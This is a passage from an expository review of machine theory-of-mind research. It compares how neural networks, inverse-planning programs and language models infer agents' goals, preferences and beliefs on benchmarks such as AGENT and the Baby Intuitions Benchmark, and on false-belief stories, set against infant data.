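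Training on both types raised the network's score on the first to 82%, the same as a person's. But a network trained on only one type scored 48% on the other, regardless of which type it trained on, so the network had probably learned something specific to each layout.

These results are weaker evidence about networks in general, because the training set has only 1,920 trials. Shu and colleagues say that a network can't learn the task from those trials without other knowledge. BIPaCK already had a planner and needed the trials only to adjust it. BIPaCK could still wrongly predict, for example, that an agent would walk around a wall when the agent in fact jumped over it, because its estimate of the effort of jumping was wrong.

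### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

At about the same time, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, built a similar test with simple shapes on a grid seen from above. Eight clips introduce an agent, and a ninth shows what it does next. In one task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swap places. A program that only matches movements will wrongly predict that the agent returns to the old place, where the other object now is.

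The benchmark supplies 28,000 simpler episodes for training, all with expected endings. Some show an agent crossing the grid to a single object, and others show it choosing between two objects beside it. The test episodes combine the two. The networks predict the agent's next move or the next video frame, and surprise is measured as their largest error at any point in the clip.

A later program, from Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, used a video transformer, a network that relates the frames of a video to one another. Another later program, IRENE, from Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling's *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (2024), describes each frame as a set of objects and their spatial relations.

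Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) used inverse planning instead in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their program, HBToM, learns each agent's β and how likely the agent is to choose each object. If it starts with a uniform prior over two objects and sees an agent go to the same one eight times, the probability that the agent will choose it again rises to 9/10. For an agent it has never seen, the probability of choosing that object stays at 1/2.

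The table gives the share of pairs in which each program was more surprised by the right clip:

| What the program has to expect | First networks | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants an object, not a place | 26.3–48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| A new agent may want something else | 48.2–50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| It settles for the other object if it can't reach its favourite | 74.0–81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
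| It takes the short path once a wall has gone | 92.8–99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| An agent that wasted effort before may do so again | 50.1–73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| It fetches a key if a barrier blocks the object | 47.1–62.9% | 64.2% | 83.5% | 99.7% |
| It ignores the key if the barrier blocks nothing | 55.2–78.2% | 91.9% | 52.4% | 97.0% |

The first networks were good at finding short paths. But in about 70% of the preference trials, two of them predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The third learned a preference for places and scored well below chance.

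In the last two rows, the key is a sub-goal only when the barrier is in the way. A program that always predicts the agent will go straight to the object fails the first of these tests and passes the second, while one that predicts the agent will fetch the key whenever there is a barrier does the opposite. The video transformer's scores resemble those of the first program, and IRENE's resemble those of the second. On each row, at least one network scored about 75% or more, but no network did so on all of them.

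Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with HBToM because HBToM turns its measure of surprise into a rating with classifiers tuned on artificial episodes similar to the test. This is a fair objection to the exact scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference on preferences, where IRENE was at chance. HBToM also started with the rules of the grid, including how keys work.

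HBToM scores near 100%, but that doesn't make it a good model of a baby. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the clips to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The 58 infants in the larger of two experiments looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of six tasks. These were the task in which the objects swap places and the one in which an efficient agent takes a needless detour. The infants may have failed the task with a key because they had never handled anything like the key.

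The first networks shared the infants' expectation of efficiency but not their expectation that agents want objects. Stojnić and colleagues measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants'. The errors ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical model that was never surprised would have had a lower error, 0.143, partly because the infants showed few clear expectations. Hein and Diepold found that their video transformer came closer to the infants but tended to rely on peculiarities of the training data.

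### Stories told in words

Language models learn from far more material, including many explanations of why people did things. They first did well on false-belief stories, such as one in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the model must say where Anna will look. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports an experiment in which two early GPT-3 models solved 10% of such tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo 35% and GPT-4 90%. The researchers suggested that theory of mind had emerged by itself as the models' language skills improved.

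Psychologists have used stories like this since the 1980s, so a model may have read many of them along with the answers. A small change to the story can test for this. If Anna watches through a window while Ben moves the keys, nearly every word stays the same, but she will now look on the shelf. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Ullman as evidence that the models' success was fragile when researchers altered the tasks. It also cites several other studies in which models did worse than people.

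Liao and colleagues made such changes systematically in 50 stories, varying where an object went and who saw it move. Without its separate record of what each character knew, their GPT-4o program always identified the object's location correctly but was usually wrong about the beliefs of characters who hadn't seen it move, giving them knowledge that only the reader had. It got every version in a matched set right 12% of the time, compared with 96% with the record.

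These models are more than two years old, and newer models have improved greatly at other tasks, so we should not assume that the models of December 2026 would fail in the same way. But the earlier successes on familiar stories don't show that the problem has gone away.

Researchers disagree about what such tests should measure. The psychologist Geoff Bird told a workshop in January 2026 that the field should abandon inadequate tests. According to *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), he described the ability to generalise a person's traits from one context to another as central to theory of mind. A false-belief story about a stranger barely tests this ability. AGENT and BIB come closer, because a program has to use what an agent did in one scene to predict what it will do in another.

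### Paths and pictures

The answer to a question about an unfamiliar path is less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested several language models on an agent's movements across a grid. The models did worse when they answered directly, or after ordinary step-by-step reasoning, than when a program led them through inverse planning. With this help, GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an optimal observer. The paper did not collect human judgments for the task. Since the same model did better with the program, GPT-4o seems to have been able to predict a good deal of what agents would do, but without help it did not reliably use this ability to infer what they wanted.

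Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, changed the rules of the game with doors, keys and gems but kept the pictures the same. In the basic version, a red key opens a red door. In three variants, a door needs two keys, a key opens every door of its colour, or a key opens a door of a different colour. If the agent picks up a red key, the gem behind the red door is a likely goal when keys open doors of their own colour and an unlikely one when they open doors of a different colour. Each variant had 16 matched pictures, and 20 people judged each version of the game.

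The researchers compared several models with LIRAS, a hybrid in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the instructions and pictures into a small model of the world and a separate program does the inverse planning. LIRAS matched people's judgments best. OpenAI's larger model o3 often failed to combine the written rule with what happened in the pictures. Gemini on its own did much worse, and its answers sometimes correlated negatively with people's.

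These models might have misread the pictures. Many models are poor at this. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested were near chance at telling patterns of motion apart, and *BabyVision* (2026), a set of 388 questions about basic visual skills, found a substantial gap between models and people. But Ying and colleagues also let Gemini answer after it had built the same world model that LIRAS uses, and it still did significantly worse than the full program. So reading the scene was only part of the problem for this version of Gemini, which has since had several successors.

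Networks can also learn from paths alone. Doering and colleagues simulated people walking to 24 places on a map, such as classrooms and places to eat. Each person had stable preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. The researchers trained transformers on 2,040 walks and compared them with an inverse planner that knew roughly how the simulated people choose their routes. The table shows how often each identified the destination when people had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training:

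| Program | 25% of the path | 50% | 75% | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, current walk only | 12.5% | 25.8% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| Network, earlier walks as well | 17.4% | 26.3% | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| Network that also infers beliefs and preferences | 19.4% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Inverse planner | 24.8% | 34.0% | 48.3% | 94.4% |

Halfway along the path, the best network did as well as the planner, which supports the idea that a network can learn to go directly from actions to goals. Part of the large gap at the end is unrelated to planning, because the network averages over every point on the path and so gives little weight to the last one, the destination. However, the study tested new people and new beliefs on the same map, and a learned shortcut should work in that kind of setting.

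### Costs and internal states

Researchers can test whether a program weighs cost against reward by changing only the cost. In the earlier barrier example, with the same four possible rewards and a β of 2, an agent that jumps a barrier of cost 1 to reach an object probably values the object at about 2.4. If the barrier costs 3, the estimate rises to about 3.1. The estimate should not rise if the higher barrier is outside the agent's path. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends this kind of test, in which researchers state beforehand which patterns of behaviour should appear under controlled changes.

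AGENT's trials on cost and reward come closest to such a test for networks, and the network passed only when it had trained on the same type of trial. The tests of LIRAS and its rivals include Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' problem with coloured ground and packages, but their main measure is overall agreement with people. A model could agree fairly well by using the simple rule that agents like best whatever they work hardest for, which might also explain the infants' looking times. Only tests that vary the cost in graded steps can rule this out.

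The best network in the walking study has separate parts for preferences and beliefs, so Doering and colleagues could edit one without changing the rest. When they replaced a person's inferred preferences with a hand-made set that favoured one kind of place, the probability the network gave to that kind of destination halfway along the path rose by 0.34 on average. Marking the true destination as closed usually made the network less likely to predict it.

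These parts therefore affect what the network predicts, which is better evidence than finding information about goals inside it. But its designers built these parts in and trained them with the correct answers. The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs, scoring 33% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Removing the part that represents people's beliefs changed its accuracy in predicting their destinations by less than one percentage point.

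To study emergence, researchers would have to find such states in a network that nobody had trained to have them, then edit them in the same way. In a language model, changing the state for "she wants the banana" should change both the route the model predicts and its explanation of the route she has already taken. If the edit changed only the explanation, the model might have learned how people talk about goals without using goals to predict behaviour.

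### Built in or learned

The argument for building in structure is that no training set can cover every possible change. A single sentence about which keys open which doors can reverse what a path implies about an agent's goal, and a planner can handle this by running again with the new rule. In AGENT, leaving a whole scenario out of training lowered BIPaCK's score by 2 percentage points and the network's by 19. HBToM needs eight clips to learn what a new agent likes, while the networks needed thousands of episodes to learn how agents behave at all.

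This structure is hard to supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic settings and more complex goals take more design work. BIPaCK needs an accurate reconstruction of the scene and a model of its physics, which a robot in a real kitchen may not have.

Those who expect networks to learn the calculus from data can reply that the networks in AGENT and BIB were small and had seen little except moving shapes. Later networks improved on some of the tasks that the first ones had failed, and IRENE did best when it trained on all four kinds of practice episode, even though some seemed unrelated to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, general training produced a model that wrote its own simulator and planner. A model that can write a planner can do inverse planning by running it once for each possible goal. In LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash already wrote the world model and the list of possible goals,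 and people supplied only the planner and the inference program.

Language models have the advantage of learning from text by people who already explain behaviour by goals, costs and beliefs. Their success is harder to interpret because they learn from the results of the calculus as well as from behaviour. The difference need not concern a developer who wants a helpful machine, but it matters for the question about infants, who can't read explanations. Shu and colleagues conclude that a model must either acquire a representation of how agents plan or have one built in.

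A fairer comparison with infants would train a network on a wide variety of behaviour, without verbal descriptions, and then test it with obstacles and costs it had never seen. The first BIB networks were trained this way, but only on behaviour from one small grid world.
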